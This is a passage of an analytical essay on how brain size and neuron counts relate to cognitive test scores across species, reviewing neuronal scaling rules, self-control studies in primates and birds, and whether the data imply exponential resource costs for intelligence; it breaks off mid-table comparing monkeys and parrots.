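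Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defends the usual figure but recommends caution in using the numbers, and stresses how hard it is to obtain human brains for such work. Goriely seems right that the data don't support a figure as precise as 86 billion. This imprecision matters little for judging how many resources intelligence requires, because the whole disputed range, from 61 to 99 billion, spans a factor of 1.6, and a comparison has to span at least a factor of ten to distinguish exponential from polynomial growth.

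### How brain mass grows with neurons

Once researchers had counted neurons in many species, they could ask how much heavier a brain becomes as it gains neurons. Within a group of related animals the answer is close to a power law, which they call a neuronal scaling rule:

M = a · N^k

where M is mass, N is the number of neurons, and a and k are constants for that group. If k is 1, a brain with ten times the neurons is ten times as heavy. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues give the exponents for primates and for a combined sample of other mammals, which includes rodents, carnivores, hoofed animals and marsupials. Birds have scaling rules of their own.

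| Part of the brain | Group | Exponent k | Increase in mass for ten times the neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain | Primates | 1.13 | 13 times |
| Whole brain | Other mammals | 1.29 | 20 times |
| Cortex | Primates | 1.09 | 12 times |
| Cortex | Other mammals | 1.58 | 38 times |

In most mammals, then, a cortex with more neurons also has larger ones, counting all their branches, so a cortex with ten times as many neurons packs them only about a quarter as densely. Primates largely avoid this drop in density. If the human cortex followed the rule for other mammals, it would have to weigh roughly 20 kg to hold its 16 billion neurons, nearly three times as much as the whole brain of a fin whale.

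In rodents, brain size increases as a power of the number of neurons. Magielse and colleagues call this increase "exponential", but they are using the word loosely, because a power law is polynomial. The relation therefore doesn't prove that greater intelligence requires exponentially more physical resources.

The scaling rules also imply that, within one group, switching from neurons to mass can't change whether the resources needed grow exponentially or polynomially with ability. If each additional unit of ability takes ten times as many cortical neurons, it takes 12 times the mass of cortex in primates and 38 times in other mammals. Growth in mass is steeper but still exponential. If the number of neurons instead grows as the square of ability, the mass of the cortex grows as ability to the power of roughly 2.2 in primates and 3.2 in other mammals, which is still polynomial. In a mixed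 sample, the switch can easily turn one kind of growth into the other, because a monkey and a giraffe with the same number of cortical neurons have brains of very different mass.

### The elephant and the whale

The African elephant was an important test because its brain has three times the mass of ours. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues used the fractionator to count 257 billion neurons in the brain of one adult male, about three times the human number. But 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum. The cortex had more than twice the mass of a human cortex but only 5.6 billion neurons, about a third as many.

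Most mammals have about four neurons in the cerebellum for each one in the cortex, but the elephant has 45. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues suggest that elephants use the extra neurons for the trunk or for communicating with very low-pitched sounds. No direct evidence from the elephant's neural connections supports either explanation.

Neuron counts for whales are more disputed. A 2007 study using stereology estimated that a minke whale's cortex had 12.8 billion neurons, and other researchers used the same method to estimate more than 37 billion for the pilot whale, over twice the human number. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues ground up the right half of one adult male minke's brain, counted the neurons and doubled the total. They found 57.5 billion neurons in the whole brain but only 3.2 billion in the cortex. That is close to the 3.4 billion expected for a cortex of that mass under the scaling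 rule for non-primate mammals, whereas a primate cortex of the same mass would have about 36 billion.

They attribute the earlier estimate to sparse sampling. The 2007 study used 12 or 13 slices out of more than 3,000 and counted at most 215 neurons per brain. They calculate that the average sampling frame contained less than one neuron. The same frames contained many of the more numerous non-neuronal cells, and the two studies roughly agree on the number of those cells.

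The table lists brain mass and measured numbers of cortical neurons. Most of the neuron counts come from the compilation by Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues. The giraffe was a juvenile.

| Animal | Brain mass | Neurons in the cortex | Cortical neurons per gram of brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| African elephant | 4,619 g | 5.6 billion | 1.2 million |
| Minke whale | 2,684 g | 3.2 billion | 1.2 million |
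| Human | 1,460 g | 16.3 billion | 11 million |
| Giraffe | 700 g | 1.7 billion | 2.4 million |
| Chimpanzee | 449 g | 6–7 billion | 14 million |
| Baboon | 152 g | 2.9 billion | 19 million |
| Rhesus monkey | 93 g | 1.7 billion | 18 million |

A giraffe and a rhesus monkey have the same number of cortical neurons, though the giraffe's brain is more than seven times as heavy.

Researchers still disagree about how many cortical neurons the killer whale has. Ridgway, Brownson and colleagues (2019), in *Higher neuron densities in the cerebral cortex and larger cerebellums*, claim that it has more than any other mammal, which would mean more than the 37 billion reported for the pilot whale. They measured neuron density at four sites and multiplied the average by the volume of the cortex. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues predict only 4.7 billion from the scaling rule for whales and hoofed animals,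 about an eighth of the pilot whale figure. They object that Ridgway and colleagues gave each layer of the cortex equal weight in the average, although the outermost layer is thick and has almost no neurons.

That error is real but probably small. If the outermost layer takes up a third of the thickness and the other five share the rest equally, the average density in the killer whale falls from about 16,300 neurons per cubic millimetre to 13,100, which leaves most of the eightfold gap unexplained. The minke result makes the lower figure more likely, but it comes from one animal of another species, and 4.7 billion is a prediction. A fractionator count of a killer whale would be very useful. If the true number were twice the human one, counting cortical neurons would have the same problem as weighing brains, because it would also rank killer whales above humans.

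### Why researchers came to favour pallial neurons

One theoretical reason to count neurons is that they carry and combine signals, while the brain's other cells mostly support them. The density of these support cells is nearly constant across mammals, so brain mass follows their number almost exactly. Brain mass is therefore a better measure of support cells than of neurons when comparing different kinds of mammal.

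Planning and reasoning depend heavily on the pallium, so its neurons are the obvious ones to count. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues call the number of pallial neurons the strongest anatomical correlate of cognitive ability across vertebrates. That claim depends on how well the number predicts test scores.

Another argument for counting cortical neurons is that this measure puts humans first, but that argument deserves some suspicion. Before their elephant study, Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues had proposed that the combined number of neurons in the cortex and the cerebellum was the best correlate of cognitive ability. An elephant has about three times as many of these neurons as a person. After counting them, the researchers concluded that the number in the cortex mattered and the number in the whole brain did not. The revision may well be correct, but once researchers have adjusted a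 measure to put humans first, that ranking can't count as evidence for the measure, and the support has to come from other species.

Leaving out the cerebellum is also harder to defend than it once was. Magielse and colleagues review evidence that it contributes to working memory, decision-making and social understanding, and that its outer parts have expanded greatly in apes and humans. Most mammals have about four cerebellar neurons for each cortical one, so including the cerebellum multiplies their totals by about five and hardly changes how they compare. It matters more for the elephant, the minke whale and the brown bear, which have far more cerebellar neurons than this ratio predicts.

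### What a neuron count leaves out

Counting neurons ignores the differences between them. Neurons in the elephant's cortex, including all their branches, are on average 10 to 40 times as large as those in other mammals. Larger neurons may have room for more connections, so a count may underrate the elephant. But size alone doesn't guarantee more connections. Cortical neurons in the minke whale have shorter and less branched dendrites (the fibres that receive signals) than those in the giraffe, and fewer of the small spines where many synapses form. The whale's neurons may also use much of their energy to produce heat. Ridgway and colleagues, whose numbers favour the whales, concede that neurons from different species may not be comparable.

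Connections could be the better resource to count, since the number of synapses in a human brain could double while the number of neurons stayed the same. A total neuron count also doesn't distinguish between types of neuron, or between neurons that handle raw sensation and those in the association areas, where the brain combines information from several senses. Two animals with equal totals may therefore have very different numbers of neurons available for solving problems.

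A neuron count also doesn't measure how quickly signals cross the brain. Signals take longer to cross a large brain than a small one unless the large brain's axons are thicker, and thicker axons take up space and add mass. A compact brain may therefore do more per second with the same number of neurons. Brains also differ in energy use per neuron, which the count doesn't measure either.

Neurons can't be counted in extinct animals, because a fossil skull preserves the brain's volume but not its cells. Estimating an early human's neuron count therefore requires converting brain volume with the scaling rule for living primates. Goriely warns that such rules depend on counts from very few individuals. The conversion is reasonable for a close relative of living apes, but for an animal whose group has no living members, a researcher must first guess which rule applies.

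## Comparing test scores with brain size across species

Once researchers have chosen a test and a way to measure brains, the comparison itself takes four steps.

1. Give the same test to many species and average the scores within each one.
2. Take the logarithm of each species' brain size. With logarithms to base two, one unit is one doubling.
3. Fit a line that predicts score from the logarithm of brain size, allowing for the fact that some of the species are close relatives.
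4. Fit curves of other shapes to the same points and see whether they do any worse.

Most studies stop after the third step, which shows whether larger brains go with higher scores. The exponential claim depends on the fourth.

### Allowing for shared ancestry

An ordinary regression treats every species as a separate piece of evidence. Chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans all have large brains and do well on most tests, but they may have inherited both traits from one ancestor. Counting them as four independent cases would then exaggerate the evidence.

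A phylogenetic regression corrects for this with the family tree. It fits the usual line,

score = a + b · log₂(V) + e

where V is brain volume, b is the gain per doubling and e is the amount by which a species misses the line. An ordinary regression assumes that the misses of different species are unrelated. A phylogenetic regression assumes that the correlation between two species' misses is λ · t, where t is the fraction of the tree's history that their lineages shared before they split. For a tree that includes birds and mammals, whose lineages split roughly 292 million years ago, t is about 0.99 for chimpanzees and bonobos and zero for chimpanzees and finches. The data determine λ, which runs from 0 (ancestry makes no difference) to 1 (relatives resemble each other as much as the tree predicts). When λ is high, two close relatives with similar scores count as little more than one observation,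 while a large difference between them counts heavily.

Phylogenetic correction can change the slope as well as the confidence in it. In *The degree of altriciality and performance in a cognitive task show correlated evolution*, Chiappa, Singh and Pellicer (2018) tested whether animals do better on a self-control task if their young depend on their parents for a larger share of their lifespan. They ran regressions with and without the correction on the same 31 species of birds and mammals. Each explained about a quarter of the variation in scores, but the slope was twice as steep in the phylogenetic regression (λ = 0.94). The estimated gain in test score per doubling of brain size could shift in the same way.

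### Absolute size predicts better than relative size

Deaner and colleagues used a general score for primates, which they had worked out from 30 laboratory procedures, to compare measures of the brain. They published the result in 2007 as *Overall brain size, and not encephalization quotient, best predicts cognitive ability across non-human primates*. According to Grand Valley State University's *Bigger Is Smarter!*, of the eight measures they tested, whole-brain size and neocortex size (the neocortex is most of the cortex in mammals) were equally good predictors of the score, whereas the measures that corrected for body size did not predict it well. Changing the statistical assumptions made no difference.

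Deaner thought that large animals probably need some extra brain to run their bodies, and pointed out that men have larger brains than women although the sexes don't differ consistently in IQ. But he argued that removing the whole effect of body size also removes much of the difference in ability. He added that the team lacked data on enough species to settle how large the correction should be. This score can't show the shape of the relationship between brain size and ability, because the spacing between scores comes partly from an assumed bell curve.

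Susanne Shultz and Robin Dunbar found a similar result using tests of executive function, the mental skills that control attention and action. They collected scores on eight tasks for 46 primate species from 17 genera. Absolute measures of the brain predicted performance much better than relative ones. The best single predictor was the size of the hippocampus, a structure important for learning and memory. The best model also included total brain size and the relative size of the neocortex.

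A collection of this kind has many gaps. *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals or birds* (Dunbar and Shultz, 2025) uses a version with 39 species and nine tasks, in which the average species had taken only 2.7 tasks. Two species may therefore have no task in common, and one may appear cleverer because its tasks were easier.

The best way to avoid this problem is to give every species the same test. In *The Evolution of Self-Control* (2014), MacLean, Hare and colleagues tested 567 animals from 36 species, including 23 primate species. They used two tasks in which an animal must hold back an unhelpful movement.

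- In the cylinder task, the animal learns to take food from the open end of an opaque tube. The researchers then replace it with a transparent tube. Over ten trials, they count how often the animal goes to the end instead of bumping into the side. They tested 439 animals of 32 species.
- In the A-not-B task, the animal finds food three times in the same one of three containers. The researchers then put the food there again but move it to another container while the animal watches. The score for a species is the percentage of animals that search the new place first, with one trial each. They tested 344 animals of 27 species.

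For the 23 species that took both tests, MacLean and colleagues averaged the two scores into a composite. They measured brain size as the volume of the brain cavity. The logarithm of this volume explained between 43% and 60% of the variation in cylinder and composite scores across all species, and between 55% and 68% among primates. Across all species, brain volume relative to body mass explained only 3% of the variation in the composite and the encephalization quotient explained 33%, both much less than absolute volume did.

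This is good evidence that larger brains go with better performance on these tasks, but weaker evidence that brain volume is the cause, because several other traits vary with it. MacLean and colleagues also tried predicting the composite score from body mass alone, and compared the two models using the Akaike information criterion, a measure of how well a model fits. Researchers usually ignore differences of less than two units on this measure. The brain volume model fit better by 3.12 units among primates but by only 0.77 across all species, so in the full sample body mass predicted scores about as well as brain volume.

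Diet may also explain some of the differences in scores. Among primates, species that eat a wider range of foods scored higher. Breadth of diet and brain volume together explained about four-fifths of the variation among 14 species, and breadth of diet had the larger independent effect. Intelligence may let an animal exploit more kinds of food, a varied diet may supply the energy for a larger brain, or both. Stevens (2014) compared the patience of 13 primate species and found that a composite of body mass, brain size, lifespan and home range predicted how long they waited, so that result also can't isolate the contribution of the brain.

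### The gain per doubling

The slope of MacLean and colleagues' line matters more for the cost of intelligence than the percentage of variation it explains. They fitted it to transformed scores, but an approximate slope in percentage points follows from three quantities:

gain per doubling = r · (spread of scores) / (spread of log₂ V)

Here r is the correlation between score and log volume, and each spread is a standard deviation. If brain volume explains 43% of the variation, r is 0.66, and if it explains 60%, r is 0.77. Chiappa and colleagues list cylinder scores for 31 of the 32 species, with a mean of 64.5% and a standard deviation of 22 points. The spread of brain sizes can be estimated from the range. The smallest brains in the sample, those of finches, weigh about half a gram, and the largest, the gorilla's, has a volume of 490 cubic centimetres. That range is about ten doublings,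 and species spread evenly over it would have a standard deviation of 2.9 doublings.

The gain is then 5.0 points per doubling (0.66 × 22 / 2.9) with the lower correlation and 5.8 with the higher one. Five or six points is a reasonable estimate for species in the middle of the range. With the transformation that MacLean and colleagues used (the arcsine of the square root of the score), the same step corresponds to about 60% as many points at a score of 90% as at 50%.

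At 5.5 points per doubling, each additional point requires about 13% more brain volume, and ten points require 3.5 times as much. Going from 50% correct to 100% would take nine doublings, or about 500 times the volume. Someone who treated the percentage as a measure of intelligence would conclude that greater intelligence requires exponentially more brain volume.

The line also predicts poorly which of two species will score higher. If brain volume explains 43% of the variation, the scores still scatter around the line with a standard deviation of nearly 17 points. When one species' brain is twice as large as another's, the expected difference is only 5.5 points, so the larger-brained species would score higher only about 59% of the time. Its brain would have to be about 20 times as large to raise this to 84%.

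The scores of individual species show how wide the scatter is. Capuchin monkeys scored 95.9% with brains of 67 cubic centimetres, and gorillas scored 94.4% with brains seven times as large. Coyotes scored 95%, but wolves, whose brains are 50% larger, scored 77.3%. Mongolian gerbils scored 68.9%, while golden snub-nosed monkeys scored 35%.

Combining many tests reduces this noise. AI Impacts' *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence across differing cortical architectures* (2019) reports that in the group's analysis of primate laboratory tests, brain size had to differ by at least about a factor of two to reliably produce a difference in measured intelligence. Smaller differences may still matter to the animals, but existing tests are too crude to detect them.

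### What other curves would fit

If test scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of brain size, each doubling of brain volume adds the same number of points, so volume must grow exponentially for scores to rise steadily. Anyone who fits such a line has therefore assumed an exponential relationship before seeing the data, and the regression tests only whether the slope differs from zero.

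Researchers use a logarithmic axis for brain size because, when brains differ a thousandfold in size, an ordinary axis the data for most species would be crowded into one corner and data from a few apes would determine the fitted line. This reason is unrelated to how much brain each unit of ability requires, so the choice of axis isn't evidence that greater ability requires exponentially more brain.

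The fourth step is to compare how well other curves fit. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* (Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues, 2016) lists brain volumes and cylinder scores for the ten best species in the MacLean sample: the four great apes, capuchins, rhesus monkeys, coyotes, dogs, wolves and western scrub jays. The table compares three least-squares fits to those ten points, with V in cubic centimetres. The power law is fitted to the logarithms of the scores.

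| Curve | Fitted formula | Variation explained | Predicted gain from doubling a chimpanzee's brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic (exponential cost) | 69.8 + 2.85 · log₂ V | 41% | 2.9 points |
| Power law (polynomial cost) | 70.9 · V^0.047 | 42% | 3.1 points |
| Straight line in volume (linear cost) | 81.7 + 0.037 · V | 44% | 14 points |

The three curves fit almost equally well. The straight line in volume is slightly ahead, but its advantage over the logarithmic curve is about half a unit on the Akaike criterion, too small to favour either. The curves still predict different gains from a larger brain. Every doubling in size adds 2.9 points on the logarithmic curve, whereas the straight line adds 3.7 points for every hundred cubic centimetres, so its gain from a doubling grows with the size of the brain.

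These ten species can't give a good estimate of the slope. Choosing the best scorers leaves out small-brained species with low scores, which flattens every curve. The prediction of 14 more points for a chimpanzee is also impossible, because chimpanzees already score 100%.

The power law's exponent of 0.047 means that brain volume grows as the 21st power of the score, so doubling the score would take about two million times the volume. This figure is not a reliable measure of how much brain volume greater intelligence requires, because percentage scores hardly change near the ceiling. The same objection applies to the exponential growth in volume implied by the logarithmic line.

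A better comparison would use all 32 species and a test that the apes can fail. Including all the species is already possible because *MacLean et al. PNAS 2014 Self-Control Data* (MacLean, 2017) provides the scores of the individual animals. The harder test would need new experiments, such as a memory test that adds items until each species fails.

### Using neurons instead of volume

In 2017 Herculano-Houzel reanalysed the self-control scores using neuron counts instead of brain volume. She argued that the number of neurons in the cortex, or in a bird's pallium, predicts cognitive ability better than brain size, whether absolute or relative to the body. Much of this idea's appeal comes from birds. A chimpanzee's brain is about 26 times as large as a raven's but has only five or six times as many pallial neurons, and both species scored 100% on the cylinder task.

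Using neuron counts instead of brain size doesn't remove the scatter among mammals. Rhesus monkeys have about 1.7 billion cortical neurons and scored 80% on the cylinder task. Baboons have about 2.9 billion but scored lower, with olive baboons at 76.3% and hamadryas baboons at 67.8%. Chimpanzees, with 6 to 7 billion, scored 100%. Three neuron counts are also too few to show the shape of the relationship.

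Researchers had counted neurons in few of the tested species, which MacLean and colleagues gave as their reason for using brain volume instead. An analyst can estimate the missing counts from brain mass with a neuronal scaling rule. Within primates, however, the estimate depends only on brain mass, so it can't predict scores any better than mass does.

Counting neurons instead of measuring brain volume changes the gain per doubling. Doubling the neurons in a primate cortex multiplies its mass by about 2.1, while doubling them in the cortex of most other mammals multiplies it by about 3. If the cortex grows in proportion to the rest of the brain, a gain of 5.5 points per doubling of volume becomes about 6 points per doubling of cortical neurons in primates and nearly 9 in other mammals. Within each group, scores still rise by a fixed number of points with each doubling.

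### Whether the result extends beyond monkeys and apes

Most of MacLean and colleagues' species are primates, so the overall result could hide a difference between groups. In 2025, Dunbar and Shultz reanalysed the scores to test a proposal by the neuroscientists Richard Passingham and Steven Wise that self-control depends on a region at the very front of the brain which only anthropoids (monkeys and apes) have.

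On the A-not-B task, only anthropoids scored significantly above the 33% expected from picking one of the three containers at random. Lemurs, rodents and birds did no better than chance. Dunbar and Shultz also report that scores rose with brain size among anthropoids (P < 0.01) but not among other mammals (P = 0.71). The P value is the probability of a relation at least this strong if brain size made no difference. If they are right, the gain per doubling on this task applies only to anthropoids, and enlarging a lemur's or a rat's brain might not improve its score at all.

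Their evidence for the difference in slope is weaker than it looks. They attribute the two P values to MacLean and colleagues, who divided their sample into primates, including lemurs, and all other species, including birds, and did not analyse anthropoids separately. The two values appear to come from that division. If so, they show a relation among primates as a whole but do not establish whether lemurs share it.

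Failing to find a correlation in a small group is also weak evidence that none exists. When MacLean and colleagues removed the elephant from the non-primates, only eight species remained on the A-not-B task. Brain volume explained 24% of the variation among them, but with so few species it would have had to explain about half to be statistically significant by the usual two-sided standard. The comparison with chance has the same weakness, since it includes only six species of lemur and their relatives, three birds and a single rodent.

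Dunbar and Shultz did not correct for shared ancestry either, on the grounds that earlier analyses had found no effect of ancestry on the results. But MacLean and colleagues found that closely related species had more similar scores than distantly related ones, and the effect was statistically significant in most of their measures.

On the cylinder task, by contrast, scores did not differ significantly between the major groups, and rodents and carnivores did about as well as anthropoids. Dunbar and Shultz think that this task measures an understanding of cause and effect, which many animals need for handling food, while the A-not-B task measures self-control. They found little correlation between most of the inhibition tasks they compared, though those comparisons involved only four to seven species. Across the 23 species that took both of MacLean and colleagues' tests, the correlation was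 0.53, which suggests that the two tests measure something in common but are far from interchangeable.

If the relation between brain volume and test score held only among monkeys and apes, that would matter more for a law about all brains than for estimating the resources needed to enlarge a fixed design. Primate brains share a plan, and among primates volume and score are strongly related on both tasks. But the primate slope could not then be applied to other animals or to machines.

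### What the tests may be measuring

Species' scores can differ for reasons other than intelligence. In the A-not-B task, each animal gets one test trial, and the average species had about 13 animals. If 60% of a species would choose correctly, the score of a 13-animal sample would have a standard error of nearly 14 percentage points from chance alone. On the line relating cylinder-task scores to brain size, a difference that large corresponds to more than two doublings of brain size.

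Kabadayi and colleagues left the A-not-B task out of their own experiments for several reasons. As they read the method, an animal that searched the middle container was scored as failing to inhibit a habit, although food had never been there and so the animal had no such habit. Performance also depends on how long the animal has to wait, how distinct the containers look and how closely it watches the food. Jelbert, Taylor and Gray (2016), in *Does absolute brain size really predict self-control?*, found that New Caledonian crows did better on the task after training to follow a human hand. Since the training did not enlarge their brains, part of the score must reflect attention to the experimenter.

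One doubtful score, the elephant's, strongly affects the A-not-B results. The elephant had the largest brain in the sample and the lowest score on the task. The relation between brain volume and score is weak with the elephant included and strong without it. MacLean and colleagues recommend extreme caution about this result, since they had only one measure for the species. Their caution is sensible, but leaving out the animal that fits worst also makes any theory look better. Elephants rely heavily on smell and low-pitched sound, so a test they can solve with those senses would be more informative than either version of the regression.

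The cylinder task depends on seeing a transparent surface and knowing that it is solid. Children need experience with transparent objects to do well on it. Kabadayi and colleagues obtained trial-by-trial results for seven bird species in the MacLean sample and found that four (zebra finches, two kinds of sparrow and orange-winged amazon parrots) improved significantly over the ten trials. The birds may have been learning about the tube rather than gaining self-control during one session. An animal that touches the tube out of curiosity loses a point, as does one that tries to grab the food through it.

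MacLean and colleagues had anticipated some of these objections. Every animal had to pass the same preliminary trials with the opaque tube, which showed that it could see the apparatus, wanted the food and could reach it. Species that needed more preliminary trials did not score significantly worse afterwards. For the few species that more than one laboratory tested, the results agreed closely. Scores also rose with Reader and colleagues' measure of general intelligence, which is based on reports of behaviour rather than tests with tubes or containers. So the tests do seem to measure real differences between species, but the preliminary trials can't show that an animal understands transparency.

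Scores on other tests track brain size less closely. *Does Size Matter?* (2026), an unreviewed preprint, cites results from a set of tasks designed for primates. On these, Old World monkeys with brains of about 95 grams matched great apes, and lemurs with brains of about 24 grams matched larger-brained primates in social understanding. If such results are typical, the slope depends heavily on the choice of test.

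### The model that explains 92% of the variation

The same preprint reports a much better fit than any of the studies above. It proposes that thought depends on electromagnetic fields in brain tissue, and that intelligence should rise with both the density and the total number of neurons. A regression on these two quantities explains 91.8% of the variation in intelligence across ten kinds of animal, from honeybees to humans. Brain mass alone explains 39.2%, and the number of neurons alone explains 64.8%.

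The ten intelligence scores are rankings based on published descriptions of what the animals can do. Whoever assigned them had to decide, for instance, how a honeybee that counts to four compares with an elephant that remembers its companions. A person who already expects animals with dense brains to be more intelligent may rank them higher in close cases. One safeguard is to have judges rank the animals without knowing their species or the theory.

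Ten animals are also too few to support more than a simple model. On average, two predictors made of random numbers would explain 22% of the variation among ten points, and the best of several random pairs would explain more. Chance can't account for 91.8%, but it makes the improvement over simpler models hard to judge. The preprint also gives inconsistent figures for the density of neurons in crow and parrot brains, which is central to its argument. One passage gives 133,000 to 278,000 neurons per milligram, and a later one gives about 40,000 for crows.

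Even if the fit is sound, it doesn't favour electromagnetic fields. Density is the number of neurons N divided by the mass of tissue M. With the fitted coefficients of 0.94 for log density and 1.09 for log number, the formula becomes

score = constant + 2.03 · log N − 0.94 · log M

This means that more neurons help and that, for a given number of neurons, heavier tissue hurts. A theory that compact brains work better because their signals travel shorter distances would predict the same thing. The preprint's correlations are, by its own account, consistent with simpler explanations based on neuron counts and connections.

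The rankings also make intelligence appear to require exponentially more neurons, because they put an equal step between each animal and the next, however large the real difference in ability. If someone picks animals whose neuron counts rise by a roughly constant factor and ranks them in order of those counts, plotting rank against the logarithm of neuron count will give a roughly straight line, whether the last animal is twice as intelligent as the first or a million times as intelligent.

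## Checking the result against birds, insects and extinct animals

Monkeys and apes share a brain plan. If an animal with a different kind of brain reaches the same score with far less hardware, the line through the monkey and ape scores describes their shared plan rather than intelligence in general. If b in the exponential formula is the same for both animals, the ratio of their hardware at that score is the factor by which the better design reduces R₀. Even a large reduction does not show how steeply the hardware requirement rises with further ability.

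Birds are a good check because their ancestors separated from ours about 300 million years ago. AI Impacts describes the bird pallium as clustered neurons, without the layers and columns of a mammal's cortex. The circuits may differ less than this layout suggests, since the *NSF Workshop Report* cites evidence of layers and columns in the sensory parts of the bird pallium. The connections to the cerebellum do differ. In mammals, signals from the cortex reach the cerebellum through relay stations called the pontine nuclei. Gutiérrez-Ibáñez, Iwaniuk and Wylie (2018), in *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit*, found that a different relay, which mammals lack, is greatly enlarged in parrots.

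### Crows against great apes

Kabadayi and colleagues gave the cylinder task from MacLean and colleagues' 36-species study to five ravens, ten New Caledonian crows and ten jackdaws. The ravens made no mistakes, the jackdaws averaged 97% and the New Caledonian crows 92%. Great apes had scored between 94% and 100%. Jackdaws did slightly better than gorillas, whose brains are 94 times as large.

The table sets these birds beside some mammals and smaller birds that other researchers tested on the same task.

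| Animal | Brain volume (cm³) | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 368 | 100% |
| Raven | 14.5 | 100% |
| Jackdaw | 5.2 | 97% |
| Gorilla | 490 | 94% |
| New Caledonian crow | 7.3 | 92% |
| Rhesus monkey | 89 | 80% |
| Western scrub jay | 2.9 | 77% |
| Zebra finch | 0.44 | 52% |
| Song sparrow | 1.06 | 27% |

The match between ravens and chimpanzees is less exact than it looks because both had perfect scores. Five ravens with ten trials each gave 50 correct answers, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 6%. More importantly, neither species could have scored higher, so a harder test might show that either one is better.

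Across ten bird species, Kabadayi and colleagues found that both absolute and relative brain volume predicted scores, though absolute volume was a much better predictor. Chappell (2016), in the commentary *Bird brains*, concludes that absolute brain size influences performance within a taxonomic group but can't explain the differences between groups. We would expect this pattern if birds and primates lie on separate curves, with a lower R₀ for birds.

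The data are too thin to show whether the two curves are equally steep. A straight line through the seven bird species with published volumes (the six in the table and the swamp sparrow, at 26%) rises by about 15 percentage points per doubling of brain volume, nearly three times the slope for MacLean and colleagues' whole sample. But the three top scorers all came from one research team, whose birds had lived with transparent objects, such as windows and plastic bottles, since they were young. That experience may explain part of the apparent effect of a larger brain.

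### The gap in neurons

Much of the difference in brain size between birds and primates comes from how tightly they pack their neurons. *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (Olkowicz, Kocourek and colleagues, 2016) used the isotropic fractionator to count the neurons of more than two dozen bird species. Parrot and songbird brains (songbirds include crows) had on average twice as many neurons as primate brains of the same mass. Parrots and crows also had a much larger share of their neurons in the pallium than primates did. As a result, a macaw has more pallial neurons than a macaque, although its brain is the size of an unshelled walnut and the macaque's is the size of a lemon.

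Neuroanatomists had assumed that larger brains need larger neurons, because the neurons have to connect over longer distances. In Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to the term ‘bird brain’* (2016), Suzana Herculano-Houzel, a senior author of the study, explains that most neurons in bird brains stay small and connect locally. Only a small percentage grow large enough to make the long connections, so the average size stays low. Flight probably favoured this arrangement, because a flying animal has to lift the weight of its brain.

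The raven and the chimpanzee show how much the choice of unit matters.

| Measure | Raven | Chimpanzee | Chimpanzee ÷ raven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain volume | 14.5 cm³ | 368 cm³ | 25 |
| Neurons in the pallium | 1.2 billion | 6–7 billion | 5–6 |
| Pallial neurons per cm³ of brain | 83 million | 16–19 million | 0.2 |

The chimpanzee's brain is 4.7 doublings larger than the raven's by volume. At 5.5 points per doubling, the slope estimated from MacLean and colleagues' data, the chimpanzee should outscore the raven by about 26 points. Its lead in pallial neurons is only about 2.4 doublings, which at the corresponding primate slope of 6 points per doubling predicts a difference of about 15 points. The two species tied, so both predictions are wrong, but the one based on neurons is closer.

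Counting neurons removes most of the discrepancy, but a factor of five or six remains. Ravens could be getting more out of each neuron, or the cylinder task could be too easy to need all the neurons a chimpanzee has. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* extends the comparison to a broader set of problems, which makes it less likely that the result is a fluke of the cylinder task. Herculano-Houzel acknowledged in 2016 that nobody had firmly established the relationship between neuron count and intelligence.

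### Parrots that failed and a songbird that passed

If pallial neurons determined performance on the cylinder task, large parrots should do about as well as crows, because their brains are at least as large and their neurons are about as dense. Kabadayi, Krasheninnikova and colleagues (2017), in *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation or is the cylinder task poor...*, tested 38 parrots of four species. The parrots averaged 45%, less than half the crows' average of 96%. Great green macaws averaged 59%, blue-throated macaws 51%, African grey parrots 34% and blue-headed macaws 33%.

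Curiosity explains some of these failures, since parrots explore objects with their beaks and tongues. When the researchers counted only touches aimed at the food, the great green macaws' score rose to 77% and the blue-throated macaws' to 67%, but the grey parrots' rose by only one percentage point. The overall average was then 57%, still far below the crows' score.

Age might explain more, since all the grey parrots and blue-headed macaws, the two species that did worst, were one year old. A statistical test found no effect of age, but it could hardly have separated the effect of age from that of species when every bird in those two species was the same age.

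Parrots, like crows and great apes, wait longer for a better reward than most other species tested, so the parrots that bumped into the transparent tube probably don't lack self-control in general.

Great tits, by contrast, can do surprisingly well. In *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird*, Isaksson, Urhan and Brodin (2018) tested 33 wild-caught birds weighing 17 or 18 grams each. Two days before training, 11 birds got a small transparent wall in the home cage, 11 got a transparent cylinder without food, and 11 got nothing. The birds given the cylinder later averaged 80% on the self-control test, the same as rhesus monkeys. The other two groups' scores were indistinguishable and averaged 61% overall.

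Isaksson and colleagues put a great tit's brain volume at about 0.4 cubic centimetres, some 200 times less than a rhesus monkey's. The figure covers only the telencephalon, the part of the forebrain that includes the pallium, so the true ratio of whole brains is smaller, though still very large. Differences between bird species are just as hard to explain by size. The great tit's telencephalon is about the size of a zebra finch's whole brain, but the great tit scored 28 points more than the finch and over 50 more than the song sparrow.

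Having a cylinder in the cage raised the birds' score by 19 points, as much as the line for all species predicts from a tenfold increase in brain volume. Only three of the 11 birds in that group succeeded on their first trial, and the rest failed once or twice first. An animal that fails twice and then never again scores 80% over ten trials, so the average measures how quickly an animal learns about the tube as well as how well it restrains itself.

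This weakens the finding that crows match apes but doesn't overturn it. The crows had plenty of experience with transparent surfaces, and nobody knows how much each of the mammals had. But the parrots had spent two months taking part in experiments through a transparent panel and still did badly. Experience with a flat wall didn't help the great tits with a cylinder either. A fair comparison would give every species the same transparent cylinder for the same length of time before the first trial.

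### Judging wild behaviour by survey

AI Impacts tried to avoid the problems of any single laboratory task by comparing what animals do in the wild. Its researchers paired each of two bird species with a monkey species that has nearly the same number of neurons in its whole brain.

| Animal | Neurons in the brain | Brain mass |
|---|---|---|
| Squirrel monkey | 3.2 billion | 30.2 g |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 3.1 billion | 20.7 g |
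| Owl monkey | 1.5 billion | 15.7 g |
| Grey parrot | 1.6 billion | 8.8 g |

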